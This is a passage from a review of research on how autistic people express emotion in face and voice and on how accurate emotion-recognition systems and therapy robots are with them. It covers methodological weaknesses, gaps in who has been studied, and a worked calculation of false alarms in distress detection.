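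Autistic viewers were no better than non-autistic viewers at reading autistic faces. Brewer and colleagues infer that autistic people do not share a style of expression and that each person differs in their own way. A few autistic viewers saw pictures of themselves and recognised the emotion in 63% of them, compared with 50% of other autistic people's pictures. This fits the inference but rests on very little data. The team also acknowledges that the sample may have been too small to reveal groups of autistic people who share a style.

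Not all research finds that autistic faces are harder to read. *Posed vs. Genuine Facial Emotion Recognition and Expression in Autism* describes an experiment in which non-autistic judges found autistic people's expressions more intense and less natural than non-autistic people's, but identified them more accurately, mainly because they were better at recognising autistic people's anger.

### What is different about the movements

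Software can measure facial movements without relying on judges' opinions. Drimalla, Baskow and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation and recognition of facial emotions in autism*, studied 37 autistic and 43 non-autistic adults in Berlin, none with an intellectual disability. A webcam filmed participants as they copied the facial expressions of actors in photographs. Software measured the movements of 18 groups of facial muscles, and the team compared them with the actors' movements.

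Drimalla and colleagues compared four aspects of the imitations:

| | Autistic | Non-autistic | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the actor (1 = identical pattern) | 0.38 | 0.38 | No |
| Intensity relative to the actor | 0.85 | 0.77 | No |
| Deviation from the actor's movements | 8.90 | 8.50 | Yes, barely |
| Time to the closest match | 3.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds | Yes |

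The difference in precision only just met the team's significance threshold (p = 0.012 against a limit of 0.0125). The evidence for the delay is stronger, and the delay could matter for software that allows a fixed time for a reaction. Autistic participants with more marked social difficulties imitated expressions more intensely but less closely. Intensity also varied more within the autistic group, so some participants were far from its average.

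Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, made the most detailed comparison. They recorded 4,896 expressions of anger, happiness and sadness from 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. They used a phone whose depth camera projects more than 30,000 invisible dots onto the face. Participants posed each emotion 16 times in silence and 16 times while saying a set sentence. Because some research suggests that autistic people's faces differ slightly in shape from non-autistic people's, the team transferred every recording to the same computer-generated face before analysing how its features moved. They also controlled statistically for alexithymia.

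Autistic participants used the mouth more and the eyebrows less to show anger. Their smiles were smaller and involved the eyes and cheeks less, and for sadness they tended to raise the upper lip. At the peak of the silent expressions, the groups differed in nearly half of the 44 measured facial movements for happiness, under 5% for anger and about 2% for sadness. Happiness also showed the largest gap in Brewer and colleagues' experiment. Smiles may be harder to recognize in autistic users than engineers often assume.

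Brewer and colleagues concluded that each autistic person expresses emotion in their own way, whereas Keating and colleagues compare autistic and non-autistic faces to speakers of different languages. If autistic people express emotion in a shared way, a developer could collect recordings from some of them and build a system that works for others. If they do not, each user's system would have to learn from that user. Keating and colleagues measured a difference between group averages, which is compatible with either possibility. In a group of 25, a few people with very small smiles can lower the average even if the rest have nothing in common.

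### Expressions that nobody asked for

A robot will mostly see spontaneous expressions, not posed or imitated ones. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments* (Briot, Pizano and colleagues, 2021) reviews 20 reports, 15 of which were original studies that measured faces by computer. Seven of the 15 dealt with spontaneous expressions. The review also summarises a meta-analysis of 39 studies, nearly all of which used older methods. The meta-analysis found that autistic people produced facial expressions less often and for a shorter time, but that their expressions were no less intense and their spontaneous reactions no slower.

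In the largest of the seven spontaneous studies, *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder* (2020), Bangerter, Chatterjee and colleagues showed three funny home videos to 124 autistic and 41 non-autistic people aged 6 to 63. Software tracked when viewers raised their lip corners and cheeks. On average, autistic viewers raised their lip corners slightly less (r = −0.17), but the cheek movement did not differ between the groups.

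A cluster analysis then divided the autistic viewers into 35 who smiled more than the non-autistic group and 89 who smiled less. The first group was younger and, according to caregivers, more impulsive. In the second group, caregivers tended to describe people who raised their cheeks less as more socially withdrawn.

It is less certain that two distinct types exist than the labels "over-responsive" and "under-responsive" imply. The top part of any group sorted by how much its members smile will smile more than an unsorted comparison group. Bangerter and colleagues sorted only the autistic participants and did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran.

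Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production*, avoided the first problem by sorting autistic and non-autistic adults separately. Their 27 autistic participants also fell into two clusters, and the eight people in one cluster reacted to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures with much more expressive faces than the rest. Eight people are too few to establish a type, but two studies have now found that some autistic people's faces are more expressive than average.

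A system with one fixed threshold for "happy" would therefore miss amusement in some autistic users and exaggerate it in others. Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues considered their software's emotion labels too immature for comparing groups, so they analysed only the amount of movement and whether it looked positive or negative.

### Alexithymia

Alexithymia can make people's reports of their feelings vague or wrong, and can also change how they show those feelings.

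Some evidence suggests that how much emotion a person's face shows is related more to alexithymia than to autism. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016) showed emotional videos to 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children while software measured their facial expressions. Children with more alexithymic traits showed less expression, whether or not they were autistic, while autistic traits, IQ and sex did not predict how much expression they showed. Briot and colleagues add that alexithymia explained about a third of the variation, and that the autistic children showed more neutral faces than the non-autistic children but similar amounts of positive and negative expression.

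In adults, by contrast, Keating and colleagues found that people with high alexithymia scores produced angry and happy faces that were more alike. When speaking, they tended to smile somewhat while posing anger and turn down the mouth while posing happiness. Autism did not predict this overlap. A classifier that relies on the mouth to separate the two emotions would have the most trouble with these people, some of whom are not autistic.

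Other differences remained after Keating and colleagues controlled for alexithymia, including the smaller smiles and less use of the eyebrows in anger. Alexithymia therefore explains some of the variation among autistic people but leaves much of it unexplained. Brewer and colleagues could not separate the effects of autism and alexithymia in their experiment, because participants with more autistic traits also had more alexithymia.

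A developer could give users an alexithymia questionnaire and adjust the system accordingly. The standard adult questionnaire has 20 self-rated statements, which makes it unsuitable for many of the children who use therapy robots. People who have trouble describing their feelings must also describe that trouble to complete it. Self-reports from these users are still useful, but a mismatch between a self-report and the system's output does not show which is wrong.

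### Voice and timing

Clinicians describe some autistic people's speech as flat and others' as sing-song or unusually loud. A system that treats an even pitch as a sign of calm would misjudge someone who still speaks evenly when upset. An unusual voice can still show what a person feels if it changes with their feelings, but comparing autistic and non-autistic voices does not test whether it does.

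There has been much less experimental work on emotion in autistic voices than in autistic faces, and Brewer and colleagues list vocal expression among the questions for future work. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Grossman, Edelson and Tager-Flusberg, who studied the faces and voices of autistic children and teenagers retelling stories and found their facial expressions of emotion awkward. As with posed faces, awkwardness does not show that viewers or listeners would misread the emotion.

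Talking also changes the face. In Keating and colleagues' spoken condition, participants said "my name is Jo and I'm a scientist" in an angry, happy or sad manner. Autistic and non-autistic people spoke for equally long and moved their faces equally smoothly, but the autistic participants again used their eyebrows less in anger. A camera-based system must then detect the anger mainly around the mouth, where speech causes the most movement. The team measured only faces, so the experiment doesn't show whether the autistic participants' voices made up for the reduced eyebrow movement.

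Systems that combine face and sound usually assume that the two express the same feeling at about the same time. The half-second delay that Drimalla and colleagues measured casts doubt on this, though it was a delay in imitation. Briot and colleagues found that when 21 autistic and 16 non-autistic children copied smiles, the parts of the autistic children's faces moved less in step with one another. If the mouth and eyes are out of step, software cannot safely assume that the face and voice are in step, and that assumption would need testing in conversation before anyone relied on it.

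### Masking

Many autistic people hide or change autistic behaviour to appear non-autistic, which is called masking. Autistic adults describe rehearsing smiles, forcing eye contact and holding back repetitive movements. Masked smiles are a serious problem for emotion recognition because outside checks can fail to catch the error. If the software labels a child's masked smile as happiness, the therapist can make the same mistake, and the child may say "fine" when asked.

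Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, call the link between feeling and facial display "weak and variable" in people generally. Someone might smile, for example, to hide anger at their boss. They explain that deliberate and involuntary expressions use separate nerve pathways. Some patients with neurological damage can smile on request but not at something pleasant, and others have the reverse difficulty. Most everyday expressions combine both kinds, so a face rarely shows feeling alone.

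Masking makes expression more deliberate, but not in all autistic people. Bangerter and colleagues cite researchers who think that some autistic people adjust their expressions to social rules less than others do, and suggest this could explain the lively faces in their smaller cluster. Such a person's face could be a better guide to their feelings than a non-autistic person's face. The experiment did not measure what participants felt, so it could not test this idea or distinguish a person who found the videos dull from one who was amused but kept a straight face in front of the researchers.

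### Double empathy

Psychologists long attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to autistic people's difficulty in reading others. In 2012 the British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that each group misreads the other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. He called this the "double empathy problem".

In a study included in the review by Briot and colleagues, Zampella and colleagues filmed 20 autistic and 16 non-autistic children and teenagers talking with their mothers and with unfamiliar adults. The autistic children smiled less, and their smiles were less well coordinated with the adult's. The unfamiliar adults also smiled less when talking to an autistic child. Part of the children's reduced smiling may therefore have been a response to the adult smiling less, which a recording of the child alone would not have shown.

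Keating and colleagues found that autistic and non-autistic people move their faces differently, which could be one reason the two groups misread each other. Another of their results fits this explanation less well. Non-autistic people whose own expressions were more consistent were better at recognising emotion in others, but autistic people's recognition was associated with IQ instead.

A strong version of the double empathy view predicts that autistic people will read one another well, but the autistic viewers in Brewer and colleagues' experiment did not. However, they saw still pictures of strangers for less than a second, and autistic friends in conversation have far more information. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a shared set of autistic facial expressions than against mutual understanding among autistic people.

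The weaker version is enough to cause trouble for emotion recognition, because when non-autistic therapists label the training data, their misreadings become part of it. Adding more non-autistic raters would not remove a misreading they all share. Dawel and colleagues warn researchers in general against treating agreement among viewers as evidence of what a person feels.

### What a posed face can and cannot show

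Most of the detailed findings above come from posed or imitated expressions. These are useful when researchers want every participant to attempt the same emotion, to measure how consistent each person is across repeated attempts, or to separate the movements people control easily from those they do not. Keating and colleagues, for example, compared 16 angry faces per person, which they could not have done with spontaneous anger.

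A posed angry face cannot show whether the same person would make that face when angry. Barrett and colleagues found that posed expressions matched the textbook patterns much more closely than spontaneous ones did, perhaps because people pose what they believe anger looks like. Even deliberate expressions vary. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* found that participants could copy photographs of all the standard expressions, but when they acted out scenarios, only their happy and surprised faces clearly matched the intended emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate consistency.

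In the posing experiments, "accuracy" means that a viewer named the emotion the experimenter had asked for, whether or not the person posing felt it. Funny videos come closer to daily life, but researchers who use them assume that a video amuses everyone. An autistic child may instead dislike the noise or feel sorry for a family whose cake falls on the floor.

Facial expressions also depend on whether other people are present. Barrett and colleagues cite two studies of judo winners in which only 8 of 55 athletes and 25 of 119 athletes showed the smile with raised cheeks that many psychologists take as a sign of real happiness. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone. So a child may smile less at a robot than at a parent while enjoying the game just as much.

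Repeating the tennis study with autistic people would come closest to answering this section's question. Researchers would record the same people during many real events, ask them or someone who knows them well how they felt each time, and compare the answers with the recordings.

### Who has not taken part

The experiments cover a narrow range of autistic people:

| Study | Autistic participants | Ages | Intellectual ability | Expressions |
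|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trevisan and colleagues | 17 | Children, about 10 on average | "High-functioning" | Spontaneous |
| Bangerter and colleagues | 124 | 6 to 54 | IQ of 60 or above | Spontaneous |
| Drimalla and colleagues | 37 | 22 to 62 | No intellectual disability | Imitated |
| Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues | 27 | 18 to 59, including the comparison group | IQ of 70 or above | Spontaneous |
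| Keating and colleagues | 25 | Adults, about 30 on average | Average IQ 113 | Posed |

The smaller studies that Briot and colleagues reviewed do little to fill the gaps. Only one of the 15 clearly included children with a substantial developmental delay, and it had five autistic participants. In most of the studies that reported sex, at least three-quarters of the autistic participants were male.

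These experiments therefore largely leave out minimally verbal people and people with an intellectual disability, who are a large share of those for whom makers and researchers propose emotion recognition. Clinics value it most for children who cannot say how they feel, but researchers know least about how feelings appear in these children's faces and voices.

The methods partly explain who is left out of these studies. Posing an expression on request requires a person to understand an instruction such as "imagine that you are very angry and show it", repeat the expression many times and sit in front of a camera. Watching a video requires much less, and a study like Bangerter and colleagues' could have admitted people with lower IQs if the wider project had not also required half an hour of tasks with sensors attached. To study people who do not speak, researchers would also need to compare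 facial expressions with something other than self-report, such as whether the person reaches for more of an activity or pushes it away.

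## Accuracy of emotion recognition from faces and body signals

Published scores for recognising autistic people's emotions range from little better than guessing to 96%. Much of the spread comes from whose recordings researchers used, who labelled them, and whether the training data included the people in the test. The strictest test on therapy recordings described here used a system that combined facial data with pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature. The system reached a balanced accuracy of 64% across six emotions, but the researchers scored it only on seconds when the child showed at least one of them.

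### What researchers have tested

Most researchers use the face to recognise emotion. Of the 27 papers that Landowska and colleagues counted by type of signal, 14 used facial expressions, ten skin conductance, eight heart rate and six skin temperature, and some used several of these. *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (Banos, Comas-González and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 papers from 2011 to mid-2023, including studies of adults but excluding robot therapy. Of these, 41 relied on the face, ten on speech and eight on a combination of signals.

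The usual targets were the six basic emotions, and 28 of the 65 papers used exactly that set. Landowska and colleagues found that researchers working with body signals mostly tried to separate happiness from a neutral state. This is an odd choice, because pulse and sweat indicate how activated a person is much better than whether the feeling is pleasant.

Banos and colleagues found that 48 papers reported their number of participants, which averaged 49 and ranged from 4 to 500. These samples are much larger than the one to seven children typical of the studies in the other review, but only 33 of the 65 papers clearly involved autistic people. Six involved only non-autistic people, and 21 did not describe the participants' condition precisely. Landowska and colleagues found the same problem. About half of the papers with emotion recognition and autistic children in their titles contained only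 preliminary work, tested on adults, on non-autistic children or without any participants.

Eighteen of the 65 papers reported accuracies above 90%, 15 reported between 80% and 90%, and 17 reported below 80%. The rest gave too little information to classify. Most of the 18 high scores came from recordings made under controlled conditions, and Banos and colleagues complain that few of these researchers explained their evaluation properly. Four teams used some form of leave-one-out test, but the review describes only one of them as leaving out a whole person. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would work with an autistic person whose data were not used to train it.

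### Face software on children's faces

Some of the difficulty comes from age rather than autism, because most face software is trained on pictures of adults and most of the robots are for children. In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five openly available programs on six collections of children's faces, none of them made up of autistic children. The programs were right 66% to 96% of the time on posed studio portraits, but 49% to 64% of the time on a larger and more varied set of portraits.

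The programs did much worse on spontaneous video. In one collection, they were right for 30% to 42% of the clips, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 34%. In another, the AUROC averaged over emotional states was between 0.54 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. Children in these videos move and talk, and most frames show no strong expression.

The programs' most common error was labelling open-mouthed faces "surprise". They were right about 69% of closed-mouth portraits and 46% of open-mouth ones, and 65% of the open-mouth errors were "surprise". They also labelled frightened faces "surprise" more often (56%) than "fear" (38%). Children often open their mouths in robot games that involve singing, making animal noises or repeating vowels, so a program with this fault would repeatedly mislabel them as surprised.

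The programs also did worse with South Asian children (53%) than with white (61%) or Black (60%) children. The set included only ten South Asian children, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

Systems that output valence and arousal instead of emotion words have the same problem. One program's valence scores agreed with the labels at 0.68 (1 would be perfect) on pictures like those it was trained on, but at only 0.21 on videos of adults and 0.22 on videos of children. Agreement fell about as much for adults as for children, so the cause is probably the change of setting rather than age.

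Evidence that autism makes face software less accurate is limited. *Empathic Behavior and Behavioral Synchrony During Video Conversations*, a study of autistic and non-autistic adolescents that used the commercial program Affectiva, cites an earlier comparison that found no significant difference in the program's detection of happy faces between autistic and non-autistic children. Affectiva treats joy as likely when it finds a smile without raised or furrowed brows. It may therefore detect smiles equally well in both groups, but this does not establish whether a smiling child is happy. In the adolescent study, three of the four participants with extreme amounts of unusable face data were autistic.

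Some robots have judged autistic children's expressions by a non-autistic standard. In *Fostering Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Silva, Soares and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on the faces of 11 adults and 32 typically developing children, then used it with a humanoid robot, Zeno, in seven sessions with six autistic children. The robot asked the child to show an emotion and congratulated the child when the classifier found a match. Keating and colleagues found that autistic adults use their eyebrows less when they pose anger. If autistic children do the same, a child could sincerely try to make an angry face and receive no praise.

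### When software supplies the labels

*A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (Bhattacharjee, Srinet and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.2% accuracy for a classifier that combined the image of the face with the positions of 468 points on it. The researchers filmed 15 children in India, aged 6 to 10 and with mild to moderate autism, who played freely while a NAO robot called their names 12 times over three to five minutes.

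The labels for those recordings came from two existing face-analysis programs, DeepFace and FER, not from people, and FER's labels counted twice as much. The 96.2% therefore measures how well the new classifier reproduces their combined labels, including the mistakes. Both programs were trained on the same general collection of face pictures, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

The team checked the labelling method against a clinical psychologist, who labelled pictures from a separate collection of autistic children's faces. The combined programs matched 90.16% of the psychologist's labels. The check began with 100 pictures and ended with 61 because the team removed some that were hard to label, which makes the method look more accurate.

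The comparison with simpler methods also looks uneven. The combined method's 90.16% equals 55 correct pictures out of 61. The scores for DeepFace alone (67.07%), FER alone (71.95%) and a plain average of the two (73.17%) do not match whole numbers out of 61, but they do match 55, 59 and 60 out of 82. The team seems to have scored the simpler methods on 82 pictures and the combined method on only 61 of them. Some of the apparent 17-point gain would then come from leaving out 21 pictures.

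Other features of the data would raise the score too. The team found a usable face in only 39.5% of the 48,891 frames and dropped the rest. Nearly half of the remaining frames (8,969 of 19,322) were labelled "neutral", while only 79 were labelled "fear", about five seconds of video from all 15 children. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so the classifier could have been tested on near-copies of its training images unless the team put each child's frames in only the training set or only the test set. Their account of the training does not mention doing this.

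Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that 11 of the 15 children showed mainly positive emotions towards the robot. This conclusion relies on the same software, and they reduced its "neutral" scores by 30% because such programs overuse that label. They also counted surprise as positive, but a child who hears a robot call out their name may look surprised without liking it.

### When people label what they see

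Turabee, Brown and colleagues (2026) labelled their data more carefully in *ASC-emotion*. They filmed pupils aged 5 to 11 at five schools in Nottingham who had an autism diagnosis, were waiting for an assessment or seemed likely to be autistic. Of 38 children, 20 boys and 17 girls stayed in the study, an unusually even balance. The children played four computer games that test attention, in 74 sessions of about 12 minutes. Eight researchers marked the recordings as engaged, bored or frustrated, using a checklist of visible behaviours from educational psychologists who specialise in autism.

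In one study, researchers replaced each video frame with the positions of 501 points on the face and body. Three classifiers trained on these points reached 86%, 94% and 96% accuracy. The two less accurate classifiers had the most trouble with frustration, identifying 60% and 73% of the frustrated cases.

The 2,511 clips come from 37 children, and the points preserve the shape of each child's face, so the 96% score applies to new pupils only if each child's clips were all in the training set or all in the test set. The labels also describe behaviours such as yawning or looking away from the screen, which the points capture almost directly. A classifier can therefore learn to label looking away as "bored" without any evidence of how the child felt.

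Turabee and colleagues describe the collection as a meltdown dataset, but they rightly did not stress the children deliberately. They let engagement and self-regulation vary naturally during the games. When a child seemed tired or asked to stop, they expected a "rumbling" stage of subtle changes in behaviour, such as throat clearing or foot tapping. The three main labels are engaged, bored and frustrated. None of them marks a meltdown, so a classifier trained on them may not recognise the minutes before one.

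Other researchers can at least download the points and check the result, which is rare in the field. Turabee and colleagues repeatedly requested two earlier collections, Meltdown Crisis and DE-ENIGMA, without success, though Landowska and colleagues had described DE-ENIGMA as openly available.

### Adding pulse, skin conductance and temperature

Researchers are drawn to body signals because a child cannot easily mask them, and because a wristband still works when the child turns away from the camera. The nerves that prepare the body for action also control the sweat glands, so skin conductance rises with arousal. Heart rate rises with arousal too, but it also rises when a child runs across the room.

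Kiejdo, Depka Prądzinska and Zawadzka (2025), in *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals*, tested emotion recognition from these signals on 99 recordings, nearly 17 hours, of autistic children meeting the robot Kaspar in the EMBOA project. Faces were often missing from the recordings. Three students chose one emotion, or none, for each second of video, judging mainly by face and body movements, and the majority choice became the label. The team trained the system on 60% of the children, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the rest, so the test was person-independent.

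They trained a separate model for each signal and a final model to combine the four outputs:

| Signal | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 71% | 26% |
| Skin temperature | 51% | 26% |
| Heart rate | 49% | 16% |
| Face (FaceReader) | 40% | 18% |
| All four combined | 68% | 64% |

Random guessing among six emotions gives a balanced accuracy of 17%, so FaceReader and heart rate were no better than chance here on their own. Skin conductance had the highest accuracy because most labelled seconds were happy and the model usually answered "happy". The weak result for heart rate fits an earlier study cited by Kiejdo and colleagues, in which heart rate was used to sort autistic children's feelings into positive, negative and neutral with 39.8% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

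The jump from 26% to 64% is surprisingly large for a combination of four weak models. Part of the gain probably came from giving extra weight to rare emotions when training the final model, which tends to raise balanced accuracy by itself. Testing a single-signal model with the same weighting would show how much of the gain came from combining signals.

The test set may also have held very few examples of the rare emotions. The combined system recognised 53.8% of the angry moments and mistook 30.8% for happy ones, consistent with 7 and 4 out of 13. For disgust, the figures were 66.7% and 33.3%, consistent with 2 and 1 out of 3. Small multiples of these counts would also fit. If there were only three disgusted moments, one more error among them would have lowered the balanced accuracy by almost six percentage points.

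Leaving out the seconds without an emotion label matters more for practical use. The system has no "none of these" option, so it always outputs one of six emotions. In a real session it would assign an emotion to every calm, unreadable or mixed moment, and the 64% figure excludes those errors. Even on the seconds that were scored, only about half of its answers were correct when averaged over the six emotions.

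In a second version, the team trained the system on the share of students who chose each emotion instead of the majority choice. Overall accuracy rose to 78%, but balanced accuracy fell to 49%. The system missed all the angry moments, nearly always labeling them as happy.

### Models fitted to one child

If autistic people each express emotion in their own way, as Brewer and colleagues concluded, a model trained on a child's own recordings should do better than one trained on a group's. Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) made an early and unusually thorough attempt to build such a model in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*. They used cameras, microphones and a wristband to record 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, during one 25-minute session each with a therapist-controlled NAO robot. At least one type of signal was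 missing from 48% of the data.

Five trained coders watched the recordings and rated valence, arousal and engagement from −1 to +1, and their average ratings became the labels. A neural network first learned from all the children's data. The team then copied its later layers into branches for each country, for boys and girls, and finally for each child, and trained each branch further on only its own children's data. The network also received a therapist's ratings of the child on 15 aspects of autistic behaviour.

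The team measured agreement with the labels using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. The personalised network averaged 0.59, the same network without personal branches averaged 0.54, and a simple linear model averaged 0.18. Personalisation significantly improved the estimates of engagement for 31 of the 35 children, of valence for 24 and of arousal for 23. It improved all three for 15 children.

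The results varied widely between children, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Personalisation also made the estimates worse for some, including the only two girls in the Japanese group, whose branch of the network had so little data that it overfitted to their recordings. Body movement was the most useful single source, ahead of the face. Body signals alone scored above 0.5 in Japan but only about 0.3 in Serbia, probably because the Serbian children moved more and disturbed the wristband.

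The test was not person-independent, because the team randomly divided each child's data into 40% for training, 20% for choosing the best version of the network and 40% for testing. A test moment could therefore come from just before or after a training moment. Each child had only one session, so the experiment could not show whether a model would still work on another day. The Southern California team's models, fitted to children's earlier sessions at home, are better evidence on that point, though from only four children.

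Personalisation also takes a lot of labelling time. Sixty per cent of a 25-minute session is 15 minutes, so five coders would need 75 minutes in total to watch it once for a single child, or nearly four hours if they rated each of the three scales separately. The therapist's ratings take up to half an hour more. A clinic could use fewer coders, but the labels would then depend more on each coder's judgement. Rudovic and colleagues suggest that the system could reduce the work by requesting labels only for moments where its predictions are uncertain.

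Adapting the software to a place and its children takes less work than adapting it to one child. A face program converts each picture into a long list of numbers, and a small final layer uses those numbers to identify an emotion. Hallmen and colleagues found that the numbers held plenty of information about children's expressions but that the final layer did not use it correctly. When they retrained only that layer, accuracy on unseen children in the two largest collections rose by 13 to 28 percentage points, and accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5 points. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 25 children, with about eight pictures each.

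The improvement did not carry over consistently to other collections of children's faces, where two programs gained four or five points, one gained nothing and two got worse. A clinic would therefore have to collect labelled pictures of the children it sees, taken in its own room. The method may not work as well for autistic children, since the experiment did not include them as a group and relied on portraits with clear labels.

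### Machines compared with human raters

In the study by Rudovic and colleagues, the five coders agreed with one another at 0.553 on average, while the network agreed with their labels at 0.59. The researchers rightly warn against concluding that the network reads autistic children better than trained people do, because the coders' figure is for one coder against another, while the network's is for the network against the average of all five, in which individual errors partly cancel out.

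A rough calculation puts them on the same footing. Suppose that 0.553 of the variation in one coder's ratings is common to all coders and the other 0.447 is that coder's own error. In the average of the four other coders, the error shrinks to a quarter, about 0.112, if the errors are independent. The expected agreement between one coder and the average of the other four is then

0.553 / [(1 + 0.553 + 0.112) / 2] ≈ 0.66.

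A single human coder would probably agree with other coders more closely than the network did, even though the network was trained on part of each child's session.

Low agreement between people about which expression a face shows also makes any accuracy score harder to interpret. Untrained adults recognised 66% of the expressions in the varied portraits that Hallmen and colleagues used, while the retrained programs reached 75% to 91%. A program can score higher than people by learning patterns specific to one collection, such as how its photographers prompted the children. That would also explain why the gains disappeared on other collections.

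Annotators can agree well when the question is simple, as it was for the Southern California researchers who marked children as engaged or disengaged. It is easier to see whether a child is playing than to choose between fear and surprise, so developers who need dependable labels have good reason to start with simple judgments like engagement.

### Recognising a diagnosis is a different task

Some studies use emotion recognition software to detect autism, and their scores do not show how accurately the software reads emotions. Rasool (2026) used home videos from the GuessWhat? game app to try to distinguish 50 autistic children from 50 non-autistic children. A program estimated which of seven emotions each face showed, and a classifier used these estimates to predict the child's group.

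With automatic estimates alone, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.54, meaning it would score a randomly chosen autistic child above a randomly chosen non-autistic one only 54% of the time. Rasool then had vetted crowd workers annotate the frames where the program was unsure or had failed. At the strictest setting, people replaced the program's output in 597 of 1,000 frames, and the AUROC rose to 0.76. The classifier identified 51% of autistic children at the loosest setting and 66% at the strictest.

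This result measures how well the program separated autistic from non-autistic children, not how well it recognized emotions. A program could identify every child's emotion correctly and still fail to separate the groups, because autistic and non-autistic children may feel much the same during a game. The study does suggest that people got more useful information from the uncertain frames than the software did. It also shows that many frames in ordinary home video were uncertain, since the automatic system performed best when people did most of the work.

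### False alarms

Distress is the state that parents and therapists most want a robot to notice, but most children are distressed for only a small part of a session. False alarms are therefore a serious problem even for a good detector. Estimating how common they are requires both the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of distressed moments it finds, and its specificity, which is the share of other moments in which it raises no alarm.

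Suppose software divides recordings into 1,000 short windows, 50 of which contain distress. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 40 of those 50 windows, along with 10% of the other 950, which is 95 false alarms. So 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of windows with distress, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alarms that are right is *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]. Changing one figure at a time shows what matters most:

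| Windows with distress (of 1,000) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 90% | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| 50 | 95% | 90% | 143 (rounded) | 48 (rounded) | 33% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% | 59 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 107 | 8 | 7% |

Raising specificity reduces the share of false alarms much more than raising sensitivity, which has little effect. In the last row, the child is rarely upset, and more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

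With four-second windows, as in the system by Kiejdo and colleagues, the 1,000 windows cover about 67 minutes. The detector in the first row would then raise a false alarm every 42 seconds on average, or about 14 in a ten-minute session. A therapist would soon learn to ignore alarms that frequent, even if each were only a small mark on a screen.

Developers can require several alarms in a row before the robot reacts. This removes isolated false alarms but does little about longer ones, such as when a child sings with an open mouth for half a minute. Developers can also make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real distress.

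Few researchers publish the figures a clinic needs to work out how often a system would interrupt a contented child. The calculation requires specificity, but Banos and colleagues name only three papers out of 65 that reported it together with accuracy and sensitivity.

### ADHD, Down syndrome and intellectual disability

There is much less evidence on people with other neurodevelopmental conditions. Only one of the 65 papers that Banos and colleagues reviewed concerned attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They listed it among types of autism, although it is a separate diagnosis that many autistic people also have. The review has no category for Down syndrome or intellectual disability, but Banos and colleagues searched for papers on autism, so research on these conditions may exist outside the review.

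In their tests on autistic children, Rudovic and colleagues broke down their results by country, gender and child, and Kiejdo and colleagues by emotion, but neither team gave a separate score for children with an intellectual disability. An average over all the children could hide the system's failures with those who cannot correct it in words.

An accuracy score from one group may not hold for another. Many people with Down syndrome have low muscle tone and often hold the mouth open, which is the feature that misled the face programs most. Children with ADHD may move more, which disturbs both cameras and wristbands, and many take stimulant medicines that raise the heart rate. Comparing each person with their own resting state might reduce such errors, but developers would still have to test this method on people with each condition, using labels from someone who knows them well.

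## Accuracy of emotion recognition from speech and text

Researchers have rarely tested speech emotion recognition fairly on autistic people. Two of the studies below tested systems on autistic children whose voices were not in the training data, and in both, accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. Most chatbots and many voice assistants now run on general-purpose language models, but no one appears to have published a test of how well these models infer what autistic users feel. Statements about these models' errors with flat voices, literal wording or echoed phrases are therefore inferences from how autistic people speak and write.

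### From sound to label

A speech system first detects when someone is talking, a step called voice activity detection. In a room with several people, it must also pick out the user's voice. It then converts the sound into numerical measurements. *Automatic Analysis of Typical and Atypical Encoding of Spontaneous Emotion* (Ringeval, Marchi and colleagues, 2016) compared sets of between 102 and 6,373 measurements, which describe the spectrum (or colour) of the voice, its source, including pitch, and its timing. A classifier learns which measurements accompany which emotion, or estimates valence and arousal.

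Newer systems often start from a pretrained speech model, a neural network that has learned the general patterns of speech from thousands of hours of recordings without emotion labels. Engineers then train a much smaller network on top of it to output emotions. At Apple, Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Speech Emotion with Label Variance and Analyzing Performance Across Speakers*, tried both approaches on podcast speech. They compared the output with human ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC),

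CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²],

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the system's scores *x* and the raters' scores *y*, σ a standard deviation and μ an average. A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls if the system's scores are consistently too high or too low.

With hand-designed measurements, the system scored 0.62 for arousal and 0.39 for valence. With Whisper, a pretrained transcription model, it scored 0.65 and 0.64. The large gain in valence probably comes partly from the words, since delight and fury can sound equally energetic. If so, the gain would shrink with a child who hums or uses only a few words.

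### New speakers

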